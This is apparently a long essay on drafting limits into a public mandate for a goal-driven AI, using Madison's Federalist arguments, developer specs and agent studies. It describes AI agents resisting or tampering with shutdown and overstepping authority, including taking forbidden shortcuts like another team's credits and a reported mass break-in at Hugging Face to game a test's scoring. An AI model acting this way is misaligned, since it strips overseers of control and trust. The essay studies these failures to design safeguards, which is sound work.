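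The disease goal offers even less protection. Clark notes that a world without people would satisfy a goal like minimizing human suffering. Such a world would also have no human disease. None of the voters who approved the ballot meant that, but the words "as far as possible" do little to protect them.

### Usurpers, minorities and mistaken majorities

This section concerns correction by people who have the right to correct the system. Suppose a general seizes the ministry and orders the system to treat only his soldiers. Refusing him isn't resistance to correction, because agents owe obedience to the principal and the people the principal has designated, and he is neither. But the system has to decide who has the right to correct it, and an AI that wanted to keep its goal would have a motive to find something irregular in every order that conflicted with that goal.

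Redirecting the system should be harder than stopping it, because a usurper could do harm by switching it off but could use it as a weapon by giving it a new goal. The system could accept a temporary stop from a fairly wide group of officials and demand much stronger proof of authority before changing its goal. If it couldn't tell whether the general or the minister was in charge, it could hand its patients over to doctors and pause, but it shouldn't fight the general's army on its own initiative. Pausing can also do harm, and a hostile official could exploit the rule, so stops might lapse after two days unless the legislature or a court confirmed them.

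Sometimes the doubt is about the law. In California, for example, the legislature generally can't amend a statute that voters passed by initiative unless the voters approve or the initiative allows it. If the disease ballot were such an initiative, the legislature's narrower goal might be invalid. The system could reasonably ask a court to decide and keep its existing goal until the ruling, provided that the court could order it to stop in the meantime. The court would then control how long the delay lasted.

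If a tenth of citizens want the system stopped because it has opened their medical records, they can't revoke its mandate for everyone else, any more than one shareholder can dismiss a company's manager. Locke thought a few people's grievances would rarely unsettle a government unless their treatment seemed to threaten everyone. But the system may also have violated the objectors' rights, which a majority vote can't excuse. They need a court that can restrain the system, and obstructing that court would be resisting correction just as much as obstructing the legislature would.

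Compliance is most painful when the majority is mistaken and the system is right. Suppose the legislature adopts the narrower goal, and the system correctly predicts 900 more cancer deaths a year. It may publish its evidence, answer questions and ask the legislature to reconsider. Then it should comply, even though some people will die who would have lived if it had resisted. Being right would not give it the authority to decide, and a rule that let it resist whenever it was sure would also let it resist when it was sure and wrong. If it complies, the legislature can restore the old goal once the deaths make the mistake obvious, whereas successful resistance would leave nobody able to correct the system's next mistake.

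An agent's duty to comply covers only lawful instructions, not whatever the majority orders. If a majority told the system to withhold vaccines from an ethnic minority, it could refuse to take part and still leave people free to switch it off or replace it.

That distinction fails when stopping would itself be the crime. Officials might, for example, order the system to shut down a hospital's ventilators because of who the patients are. A decent nurse would keep them running, and it is hard to believe that an AI should do otherwise. But almost any shutdown of a medical system causes some deaths, so a general permission to resist deadly orders would let the disease system resist nearly every shutdown. A narrow exception is safer. It would keep life support on until staff can take over, let a human court decide any dispute, and leave people able to stop the rest of the system.

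## Forbidding these means in words or relying on an implied limit

The drafter of the disease ballot could write limits into it, such as who may order a shutdown and how long a handover may take. The drafter could also leave them out and trust officials, courts and the system itself to infer them. The drafters of the United States Constitution had a similar choice. In *Federalist* 44, Madison answered critics of the "necessary and proper" clause by considering four alternatives and argued that all of them were worse.

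### Madison's four alternatives

One option was to copy the Articles of Confederation, which denied Congress any power that the states had not expressly delegated. Madison argued that Congress could read "expressly" so strictly that it had no real authority, or so loosely that the word restricted nothing. Suppose the disease ballot allowed the system only to "conduct medical research". A strict reading would prevent the system from paying its electricity bill, while a loose one would let it own 150 laboratories as a way to conduct research.

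The drafters could instead have listed every permitted means. Madison objected that such a list would amount to a complete digest of laws and have to fit every future change, because the best means often vary while the end stays the same. For example, a careful list of vaccine-making supplies drawn up in 2000 would have included hens' eggs, in which manufacturers grow influenza virus, but probably not the fatty particles that carry today's mRNA vaccines into cells. An AI system limited to that list might have spent the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic waiting for permission to use those particles.

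Madison thought a complete list of forbidden means was just as impossible to write, and that every gap in it would amount to a grant of power. For example, if the ballot banned buying laboratories, the system might lease them for ninety-nine years, and if the ballot banned the system from copying itself, it might pay a foreign company to train a successor with the same goal.

He also considered a compromise, a short list of forbidden powers followed by a general ban on anything else improper. He expected drafters to list the powers that people were least likely to claim or tolerate, and he thought this would make the general ban weaker than it would be without a list. A committee drafting the disease ballot, for example, would probably agree within minutes to forbid biological weapons and the abolition of elections, but might never discuss laboratories.

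The last alternative was to say nothing about means. Madison thought the government would then have had every necessary means by implication, so the critics would have gained nothing, and the government's opponents would have had a pretext for questioning essential powers at critical moments. The actual disease ballot doesn't mention means, so it has both problems. The system can claim that the ballot implicitly authorized its purchases, and a rival drug company could go to court during an epidemic and argue that nobody had authorized the system to rent computers.

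### Does forbidding some things permit the rest?

Madison's worry about gaps was also a leading argument against adding a bill of rights. In *Federalist* 84, Hamilton asked why anyone would forbid acts that the government had no power to perform. His example was freedom of the press. The Constitution gave Congress no power to restrict newspapers, so a clause forbidding it to do so might suggest that it had some power over them. Ambitious politicians could then claim the rest.

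This argument works only if everyone agrees that the power is absent. Hamilton himself showed how fragile such agreement is three years later, when he argued that the Constitution implied a power to charter a bank, though it did not mention banks. On the disease ballot, the words "as far as possible" already give a defender grounds to claim the power, so an explicit denial would weaken that claim rather than suggest it for the first time.

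Still, readers do infer permission from omissions, though mainly for acts milder than the ones forbidden. A café's "no dogs" sign may leave a customer wondering about her cat, but nobody would take it as permission to bring a tiger. Likewise, if the ballot let the system do whatever reduces disease except buy laboratories, it would sound as though the system could lease them, but not as though it could seize them.

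The Ninth Amendment was an attempt to block the inference altogether. Virginia's ratifying convention had proposed a rule that clauses denying Congress certain powers should not be read as extending its other powers. Madison included a similar rule in his 1789 draft, under which readers would treat each exception either as an actual limit or as "inserted merely for greater caution". The final amendment omits the part about enlarging powers and provides only that nobody may use the list of rights in the Constitution to "deny or disparage" other rights the people have kept.

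Federal courts have rarely given the Ninth Amendment any effect. In *United Public Workers v. Mitchell* (1947), the Supreme Court reasoned that if the government has a granted power, an objection based on rights reserved by the Ninth and Tenth Amendments must fail. If courts read a similar clause on the disease ballot this way, it would be nearly useless, because the system would claim that the vote granted the power. Thirty-three states have almost identical clauses in their own constitutions, and their courts have often used them to protect unlisted rights, including the right to refuse medical treatment. The clause's effect has therefore depended on the judges. A drafter would do better to borrow from Madison's discarded version and write that no prohibition in the mandate enlarges the system's powers.

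Later American history doesn't support Hamilton's fear very well. Federal power grew enormously, but mostly because Congress and the courts read the listed powers broadly, and much less because anyone inferred powers from gaps in the Bill of Rights. Federal courts have also protected the listed rights far more often than those the Ninth Amendment leaves to inference, so a public that cares a great deal about a particular limit has good reason to state it explicitly.

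### A short list that drafters can write in advance

Madison's objection to lists depends on drafters being unable to predict which means will matter. They can't predict most means of reducing disease, but they can predict the convergent subgoals, which are few and can be named without any knowledge of medicine. The theory of convergent subgoals also counteracts the bias Madison noticed, because it draws drafters' attention to acts that look sensible to a system pursuing its goal, such as buying one more laboratory, rather than to acts that would horrify everyone.

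The list of three may be too short. Bostrom's convergent subgoals also include improving an agent's own intelligence and technology, so a drafter might add self-modification. But four or five items would still be very different from the complete digest of laws Madison had in mind.

The other argument for explicit denial is that enforcing an implied limit can take too long. An implied limit restrains the system only if someone recognizes a violation and can act on it. Suppose the system buys a laboratory every three days, and a court takes nine months to decide that the vote did not imply such purchases. By then the system owns about ninety more. If the ballot had set a spending limit, the ministry's bank could have refused the first payment above it without settling what voters meant by "as far as possible". A late ruling on the second copy or the delay could be useless, because the system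 might already be beyond the court's reach.

Madison expected the states to notice when Congress exceeded its powers, because federal overreach would invade their own, and to alert the people. He thought violations by the states were more likely to go unnoticed, because no comparable body stood between them and the voters. Rival laboratories and the hospitals that use the disease system's drugs would be the natural ones to watch it, but it is buying the laboratories, and the hospitals depend on it. A written numerical limit helps here because an outside auditor can check the system's purchases against it.

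Implied limits are still needed because any written rule will have loopholes, and a system that treats the rules as its only duties may find them. The principle of legality, for example, would protect medical records that nobody thought to mention. The case for forbidding an act in writing is strongest when drafters can foresee it, the harm would be hard to reverse, and a judge might rule too late.

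### What AI developers have put in writing

AI developers have already written rules about these means. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a rule against "other objectives" that bars a model from adopting goals such as self-preservation, evading shutdown, or accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources. However, a model may take these things into account when doing so is "strictly instrumental" to following its instructions.

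That exception is a serious problem for the disease mandate, because convergent subgoals are instrumental by definition. If the system's instructions are to reduce disease as far as possible, the exception could allow nearly everything the rule forbids.

Another rule in the same edition closes most of the gap. A model must work within a scope it shares with the user, which covers the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects the user will accept and when it must ask for approval. For a business trip to London, the scope might include a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to make the bookings. The model may not acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself without explicit authorization in its instructions. It must stay within the scope even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest, but it should ask the user when a broader scope would substantially improve the results. Requiring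 explicit authorization is Madison's first alternative, but the rule applies it only to a few high-risk powers, so a model planning the trip can still fill in the missing details itself.

OpenAI also tries to avoid giving its models open-ended goals. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. The disease ballot, by contrast, gives a large public aim directly to an AI. Rules that are adequate for an assistant with a specific errand may be too weak for an AI with an aim that broad.

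In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Spec. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the new edition with the one from August. The August edition already barred models from making escape from shutdown a goal. The new one adds a separate principle that models must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and no developer or user can override it. Models may object through proper channels, but they may not obstruct this oversight directly or indirectly. OpenAI's stated reason is that a model can be confident and still wrong, so its judgment does not take priority over legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing it.

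Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI also added a rule against using delegation or indirect action to get around a prohibition, which would cover the foreign company that trains a successor. He regrets that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, although he mentions an AI model's assessment that this changes little in practice. Even under the weaker rule, a model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would impose large burdens beyond what the request naturally implies, and a vote to reduce disease does not give specific permission to take on $400 million of debt.

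Anthropic took a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. But Anthropic also says plainly that it wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems, and not to seek power in unauthorized ways. The instruction about correction would apply directly to the second copy. The instruction about power is much less decisive, because a defender of the disease system would argue that the vote authorized the laboratories.

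Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. It is meant to guide the development of models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, considers it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). THE Journal, a technology magazine, reported that a model must also fail at a task rather than work around the rules, which means that a forbidden means stays forbidden even when the goal is impossible without it.

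Three large developers with very different drafting styles all chose to address shutdown explicitly. This is some evidence that people who build these systems don't want to rely on an implied limit there. They still rely on the models' judgment, though. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address.

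A public could not safely leave its limits to these documents. OpenAI released eight editions of the Spec between May 2024 and October 2026, by 日本時事新聞's count, and the public voted on none of them. If the disease mandate relied on a developer's rule about side effects, the developer could weaken that rule without any change to the mandate. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI also admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Experiments would have to test whether written denials change what AI agents do.

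### What developers have asked the public

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, objects that when a company writes its own AI constitution, it asks people to trust it with deeply political choices. He proposes that the public draft one through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and that developers use it to train every frontier model in the country. During that process, the public could directly consider whether an AI may gain resources, preserve itself or resist correction, before anyone votes on a goal.

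Developers have tried something smaller. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and could add their own. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. The participants' principles overlapped with the company's by roughly half, and put more emphasis on objective, balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment team asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious prompts. The team compared their preferences with OpenAI's Model Spec and changed some of the spec's wording.

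These exercises show that ordinary people can contribute to rules for AI, but they are poor evidence about the three means. Participants were mainly judging how a chatbot should talk, not how much property an agent could own or whether it could keep running after an order to stop. Someone in the first exercise could have proposed a rule about shutdown, but most people have little reason to think of one when the subject is a chatbot. It would be easy to ask people directly. For example, an assembly could read a one-page description of the second copy and then choose whether to forbid it, allow it under the ministry's control, or allow it outright.

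### Writing a denial into the objective

A sentence on a ballot does nothing by itself to change how an AI system ranks its options. Engineers can add outside controls, such as the bank's spending limit, or train the system to follow the rule. They can also change what the system tries to maximize. In 2020, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a way to do this called attainable utility preservation. It penalizes an agent for acts that change its ability to achieve *other* goals. In simplified form, the agent scores an act *a* as

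*R*(*a*) − *λ* × average of |*Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(nothing)|.

Here *R*(*a*) is how much the act advances the agent's actual goal. Each *Qᵢ* measures how well the agent could achieve some other goal *i* if it switched to that goal afterward. "Nothing" means doing nothing for one step, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The vertical bars make gains and losses in ability count equally, so the penalty applies to acquiring power as well as to destroying options.

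The method makes use of convergence. Because money and continued operation help with almost any goal, designers don't have to choose the other goals very carefully. When the agent gains power, its ability to achieve even arbitrary goals will usually change a lot.

Suppose the other goals are building railways, building houses and painting park benches. If the disease system did nothing today, its abilities to achieve them would be 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. It could run a drug trial, which is worth 5 to the disease goal and would change these abilities by an average of 0.01. Or it could buy 150 laboratories at an auction that ends tonight. The purchase is worth 9 to the disease goal, but the laboratories' income would raise the abilities to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, an average change of 0.30. If *λ* is 5, the purchase scores 7.5 and the trial scores 4.95, so the system buys the laboratories. If *λ*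 is 20, the purchase scores 3 and the trial scores 4.8, so it runs the trial.

The penalty also applies to resisting shutdown. Suppose engineers will switch the system off tonight unless it prevents them. If it does nothing, its ability to achieve each of the other goals falls to zero. If it prevents the shutdown, those abilities stay at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, so the average change compared with doing nothing is again 0.30. With *λ* at 20, the penalty for preventing the shutdown is 6 points.

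A large enough benefit can outweigh this penalty, just as it can outweigh the fixed penalty for preventing a stop. If the laboratories were worth 15 to the disease goal, buying them would score 9 and beat the trial even with *λ* at 20. With an open-ended goal, the designers can't be sure that benefits will stay below any particular level. Someone also has to choose *λ*, which means deciding how much disease the public will accept in return for a less powerful system, another trade-off that wasn't on the ballot.

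The comparison with doing nothing creates a subtler gap. In the example, the auction ended that night. If the laboratories were for sale every day, a system that did nothing today could still buy them tomorrow for the sake of railways or houses. Its abilities would be almost the same whether or not it bought them today, so the penalty would be close to zero. The method works much better against sudden gains in power than against power already within easy reach.

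The researcher Stuart Armstrong identified another gap. An agent could build a second agent that pursues the main goal and holds all the power, while keeping its own abilities roughly unchanged. The formula would register little change, although the public would now face a powerful system with the same goal. The formula also penalizes a purchase the legislature has approved as much as one it has forbidden, unless designers add an exemption. Attainable utility preservation could therefore support a written denial, but the public would still need to decide which means to deny.

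### A mixed rule

Madison considered his alternatives one at a time, but a ballot can use different ones for different means. The disease mandate could omit any mention of ordinary research, leaving it to implied authority. It could forbid the convergent subgoals in general and list exceptions, each with an expiry date. Anything beyond those exceptions would need a new decision by the public or its legislature. The table gives one version.

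| Means | What the system may do | Expiry | Who can allow more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research supplies and rented computers | Whatever a reasonable agent would infer, within the annual budget | With the budget | The ministry |
| Laboratories, companies and loans | Buy laboratories for up to $10 million a year in total, and borrow nothing | Two years | The legislature up to $50 million a year, and voters above that |
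| Backups and copies | Keep up to three, each registered with the ministry and under its off switch | One year | The legislature |
| Delay after an order to stop or change goals | Take up to an hour to hand over patients | With each order | The officials who gave the order, case by case |

Under this rule, the system could buy the $4 million laboratory that its cancer trial needs, but it would have to ask voters before buying thirty laboratories for $400 million. The unregistered second copy and the long delay would both be violations, and no court would have to decide whether approval of the goal of reducing disease implied permission for them.

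The rule also changes the effect of a drafting mistake. An item left off a list of exceptions to a general denial stays forbidden until someone adds it, whereas it would look permitted if it were left off a list of prohibitions. If the drafters forgot about buying ambulances during an epidemic, patients could suffer while the legislature corrected the omission. But the denial covers only a few kinds of means, so the system wouldn't need an amendment to use a new ingredient in a vaccine. The strict reading that Madison feared would therefore block much less of the system's work.

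If the system's permissions lapse unless the legislature renews them, it loses by delaying a review, whereas it would gain by delay if they were permanent. OpenAI used the same idea in the 2025 Spec, which requires every scope to include a timer after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. For the disease system, the ballot would also need to specify who gets the laboratories when a permission lapses. If the system could keep whatever it had bought, it would have a reason to buy as much as possible just before the deadline.

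The general denial needs careful definitions. It should cover control as well as ownership, so that the system can't avoid it by taking a ninety-nine-year lease instead of buying. It should also apply the $10 million limit to the combined total for the year, including what copies and sub-agents buy. Otherwise ten sub-agents could spend $9 million each and stay under the limit. An auditor who reports to the legislature should calculate the total, because the system could benefit from an undercount.

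The thresholds for a new vote are harder to get right. If they are too high, the system can become very powerful without asking, and if they are too low, people will face so many requests that they stop reading them. OpenAI's Spec similarly warns that a user who has to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything by habit. Monthly referendums on small requests, such as microscopes, would probably have the same effect on voters, who might then approve the system's 150 laboratories without paying attention. That is a reason to leave medium-sized requests to the legislature and hold referendums only on the largest ones, with a ballot option to keep the goal but refuse the extra power.

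## What AI agents do when their instructions are silent

A spending limit on the disease ballot would achieve little if AI systems ignored written limits, and would matter less if they reliably inferred the limits people leave out. Researchers have begun to test both possibilities with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages and using other software. In most of these experiments, researchers give the agent a chance to take an unauthorized step and count how often it does.

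These agents tidied files, managed small budgets and fixed code, usually for one imaginary employer and over a short time. None had a public mandate or anything like the disease system's powers.

### Guessing what a vague instruction means

People who run software often give brief instructions, such as to delete an old copy of some code or silence an alert. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 69 tasks of this kind and 32 versions of each, or 2,208 prompts in total. The right action was the same in every version of a task, but the versions differed in how clearly they described it, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. They tested five combinations of a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek with the software that runs it, and nobody had to approve individual commands.

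Agents overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the combination, by changing the wrong thing or more than they needed to. In the runs where they acted, the range was 56% to 68%. Vague targets caused most of the overstepping. When the prompt identified the target exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, but this fell to 9% with the vaguest descriptions. Agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would affect a shared or live system, acting in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of the others.

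Naming the target therefore helped a great deal. Even then, almost a third of the agents' actions overstepped, though some of those prompts were vague in other ways, and Ji and colleagues accepted only one right action per task. Agents could also have asked what the user meant. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in roughly 40% of runs, and DeepSeek's model in fewer than 2%. OpenAI's model asked three times as often in one program as in another, possibly because the first program made asking easier.

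The disease ballot names only a goal, so the system would have to guess or ask about many of its targets.

### Exceeding authority without doing harm

An agent can overstep even if nothing bad happens. Suppose a woman asks an agent which emails she could delete, and it deletes several advertisements. She loses nothing she wanted, but she had asked only for advice.

For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and built 286 tasks from them. They ran four models on these tasks, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents did something unauthorized in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 setups.

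The researchers started from situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so this doesn't show that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday tasks. But they counted only the oversteps they had listed in advance for each task, so they may have missed others.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall to how often agents overstepped their authority, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when this would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that chance could explain. Ordinary pressures in the task led them to overstep more often than malicious instructions planted by an outsider did, at 23.5% against 17.6%. An agent trained to avoid harm and resist attackers may therefore still exceed its authority. This is a problem for the disease mandate, since most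 of the system's purchases would look harmless individually and nobody would need to trick it into making them.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The link remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the field of work. But they didn't control which agents asked, so agents may have asked more in runs where they were already being careful. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorized proposal, and a busy ministry couldn't promise to do the same.

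The study shows how well agents infer limits, but not whether writing those limits down helps, because it did not compare these instructions with versions that stated the limit.

### Shortcuts when the approved procedure fails

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) made that comparison with tasks closer to the convergent subgoals. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of money for cloud computing. The agent can cut costs and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use an account with higher priority or to interfere with a scheduled shutdown. Several of the seven shortcuts amount to acquiring resources or avoiding a shutdown, though some are not strictly convergent subgoals.

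Each model attempted each task three times under eight conditions, which gives 210 runs per condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden (the baseline) | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, with critical and existential stakes | 3 (1.4%) |
| Rule left vague | 14 (6.7%) |
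| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden, but the approved procedure cannot succeed | 37 (17.6%) |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

Agents took the shortcut more than three times as often under a vague rule as under a clear prohibition. The vague rule had nearly the same effect as permission. Agents left the shortcut alone in 93% of runs under the vague rule and in 92% of runs when they had permission to use it, probably because the approved procedure worked. Their restraint under the vague rule is therefore weak evidence that they had inferred a limit.

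Shortcuts were most common when the approved procedure could not succeed, even though the rule plainly forbade them. In the budget task, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 500 credits short. It took the credits from another team and said that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. Other AI models reviewed the 86 runs and confirmed a deliberate shortcut in 83. In 69 of those, the agent had first opened the policy or another document that set the limit, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of these cases.

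An open-ended goal would often put an AI in GLM-5.1's position, because the methods it is permitted to use always leave some disease that other methods might reduce. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not combine a vague rule with a blocked procedure, and that combination would have been the closest match to the disease ballot.

A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. With the approved procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the policy cut this to 4 of 18. Stating the specific limit in the prompt had the same effect, as did giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck. The samples are small, but the results suggest a useful clause for a mandate. The ballot could say that if the disease system cannot make progress by permitted means,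 reporting this to the ministry counts as doing its job.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for power-seeking during routine computer maintenance. Each run put one of seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave it ten tasks in a row, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge looked for acts that gained resources, evaded oversight or resisted being stopped beyond what the task required. After correcting for the judge's errors, the researchers estimated that such acts occurred in 0% to 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model, and in less than 2% for six of the seven. When they told a model outright to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so it could at least detect obvious cases.

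These rates are low, but the agents had explicit information about their permissions and tasks, so their instructions were not truly silent. Human reviewers checked all 51 cases that the judge flagged but only a sample of the rest, and could have missed subtler ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate partly because it saw the names of later tasks in a queue and started them without instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination rather than strategy. That is only partly reassuring, because a purchase the system makes out of confusion can still fall outside its mandate.

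### Orders to stop

In the best-known shutdown experiment (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026), models solving simple math problems learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The main finding, as summarized in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), was that some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. OpenAI's o3 did this often, and sometimes did it even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

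The researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but it wasn't clear which took priority. When the prompt specified that allowing the shutdown did, the models they tested stopped resisting. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that ambiguity and sensitivity to wording can explain much of the behavior.

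This reply weakens the case that the models had a general drive to survive. It is less reassuring about mandates, because a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task is still pursuing a convergent subgoal. The disease ballot is ambiguous in the same way, since it orders a result without saying whether an order to stop takes priority. One sentence could settle that, and the evidence suggests that adding it would help.

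Biyani and colleagues tested stop orders on a much larger scale. They inserted an order to stop into recordings of agents doing software work and recorded how a model responded. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the order, and ten points at which to insert it. The instructions identified a trusted operator and let the model check the order's digital signature.

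Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on sessions with real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in no more than 0.3% of tests on any of the three. Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, failed in 11.7% of tests on one of them.

The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests with no trusted operator and no way to check a signature. On the harder benchmark, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23.0%. In about three quarters of the failures in these tests, the model neither stopped nor openly refused. It usually kept working, so an overseer who watched only for refusals would have missed most of the failures.

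Ignoring an order can be sensible if the order might be fake. The researchers hid fake stop orders in files that the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine orders, also obeyed 26 of 32 fakes, while Qwen obeyed none. If an AI can't tell who is giving an order, its designers may have to choose between making it hard to stop and letting strangers stop it easily. A mandate should therefore name the officials who may stop the disease system and give the system a way to recognize their orders.

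That would not solve everything, because 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. In one test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because it had not submitted its finished work. Azarm and colleagues found a different problem when they sent models a security alert, with the correct code, telling them to abandon a task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, mostly because it treated the code as possibly stolen. Some suspicion is healthy, but a ministry can't rely on a shutdown order that works only if the system accepts it as genuine.

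These tests cover only what happens after an order arrives. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the order would count as fully compliant. They also never ran the models' commands, so a model's promise to stop does not prove that anything would have stopped.

### Rules that people write and then waive

The effect of a written limit also depends on the people who apply it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant for an imaginary day. The assistant took 11 actions its tasks required and attempted 7 that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the cases an AI reviewer sent them. The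 third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 97 of 245 (40%). The group that decided everything blocked 60%, and the group with the AI reviewer blocked 54%, though the difference between 40% and 54% was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times out of three.

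The assistant followed a script, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents infer limits. "Overreach" also has a narrow meaning here, since someone who approves the lounge pass has authorized it, even if it had nothing to do with the original request. But the result is a warning for anyone drafting a mandate, because a rule that requires asking first leaves the limit to whoever answers. If the public is sure it doesn't want the disease system to borrow money, the mandate should forbid borrowing instead of requiring the system to ask.

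### From short tests to a long mandate

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real work because it thinks someone is checking, or worse because it treats a rule as part of a puzzle, so the direction of any error is uncertain. In *Instrumental Choices*, models clearly mentioned that the situation might be a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but they could have noticed without mentioning it. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average was about 0.95 or higher for the benchmark tasks and 0.79 for the tests built from developers' sessions. Genuine transcripts scored 0.81, so the tests built from developers' sessions looked about as real as actual use to those two models.

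The tasks were also short. Zhang and colleagues allowed five minutes for each, and Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 steps. In the second study, before correction for the judge's errors, power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Hallucination may explain some of that increase, but the trend is not encouraging for a system that would run for years.

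Even a low rate matters over a long period. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 1.9% of tasks, the baseline rate in *Instrumental Choices*, and each task is independent, the chance of at least one shortcut in 100 tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.019)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.85.

The 1.9% is an average across ten models, and some did much better. But a test of 168 runs per model is too short to show that a model never takes shortcuts. A model that took them in 1% of tasks would have about an 18% chance of taking none in the test.

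It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a public mandate. Buying 150 laboratories is a much bigger step than moving 500 credits between teams, and an AI might be far more careful about it. However, the agents in these studies were barely more careful when mistakes could spread or cause direct harm. Their tasks also had an end, which the disease system's goal would not.

### A break-in that nobody approved

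One real incident involved many more agents and lasted for days. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass it anyway.

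Nobody had asked for or approved these means. The agents' only goal was to pass a test, but access to another company's computers looked useful for passing it. The incident resembles the condition in *Instrumental Choices* in which the approved procedure could not succeed, though on a far larger scale.

METR found that the agents recognized, without being told, that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined anyway because they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. An agent that infers a limit may therefore still cross it if it gives the limit too little weight.

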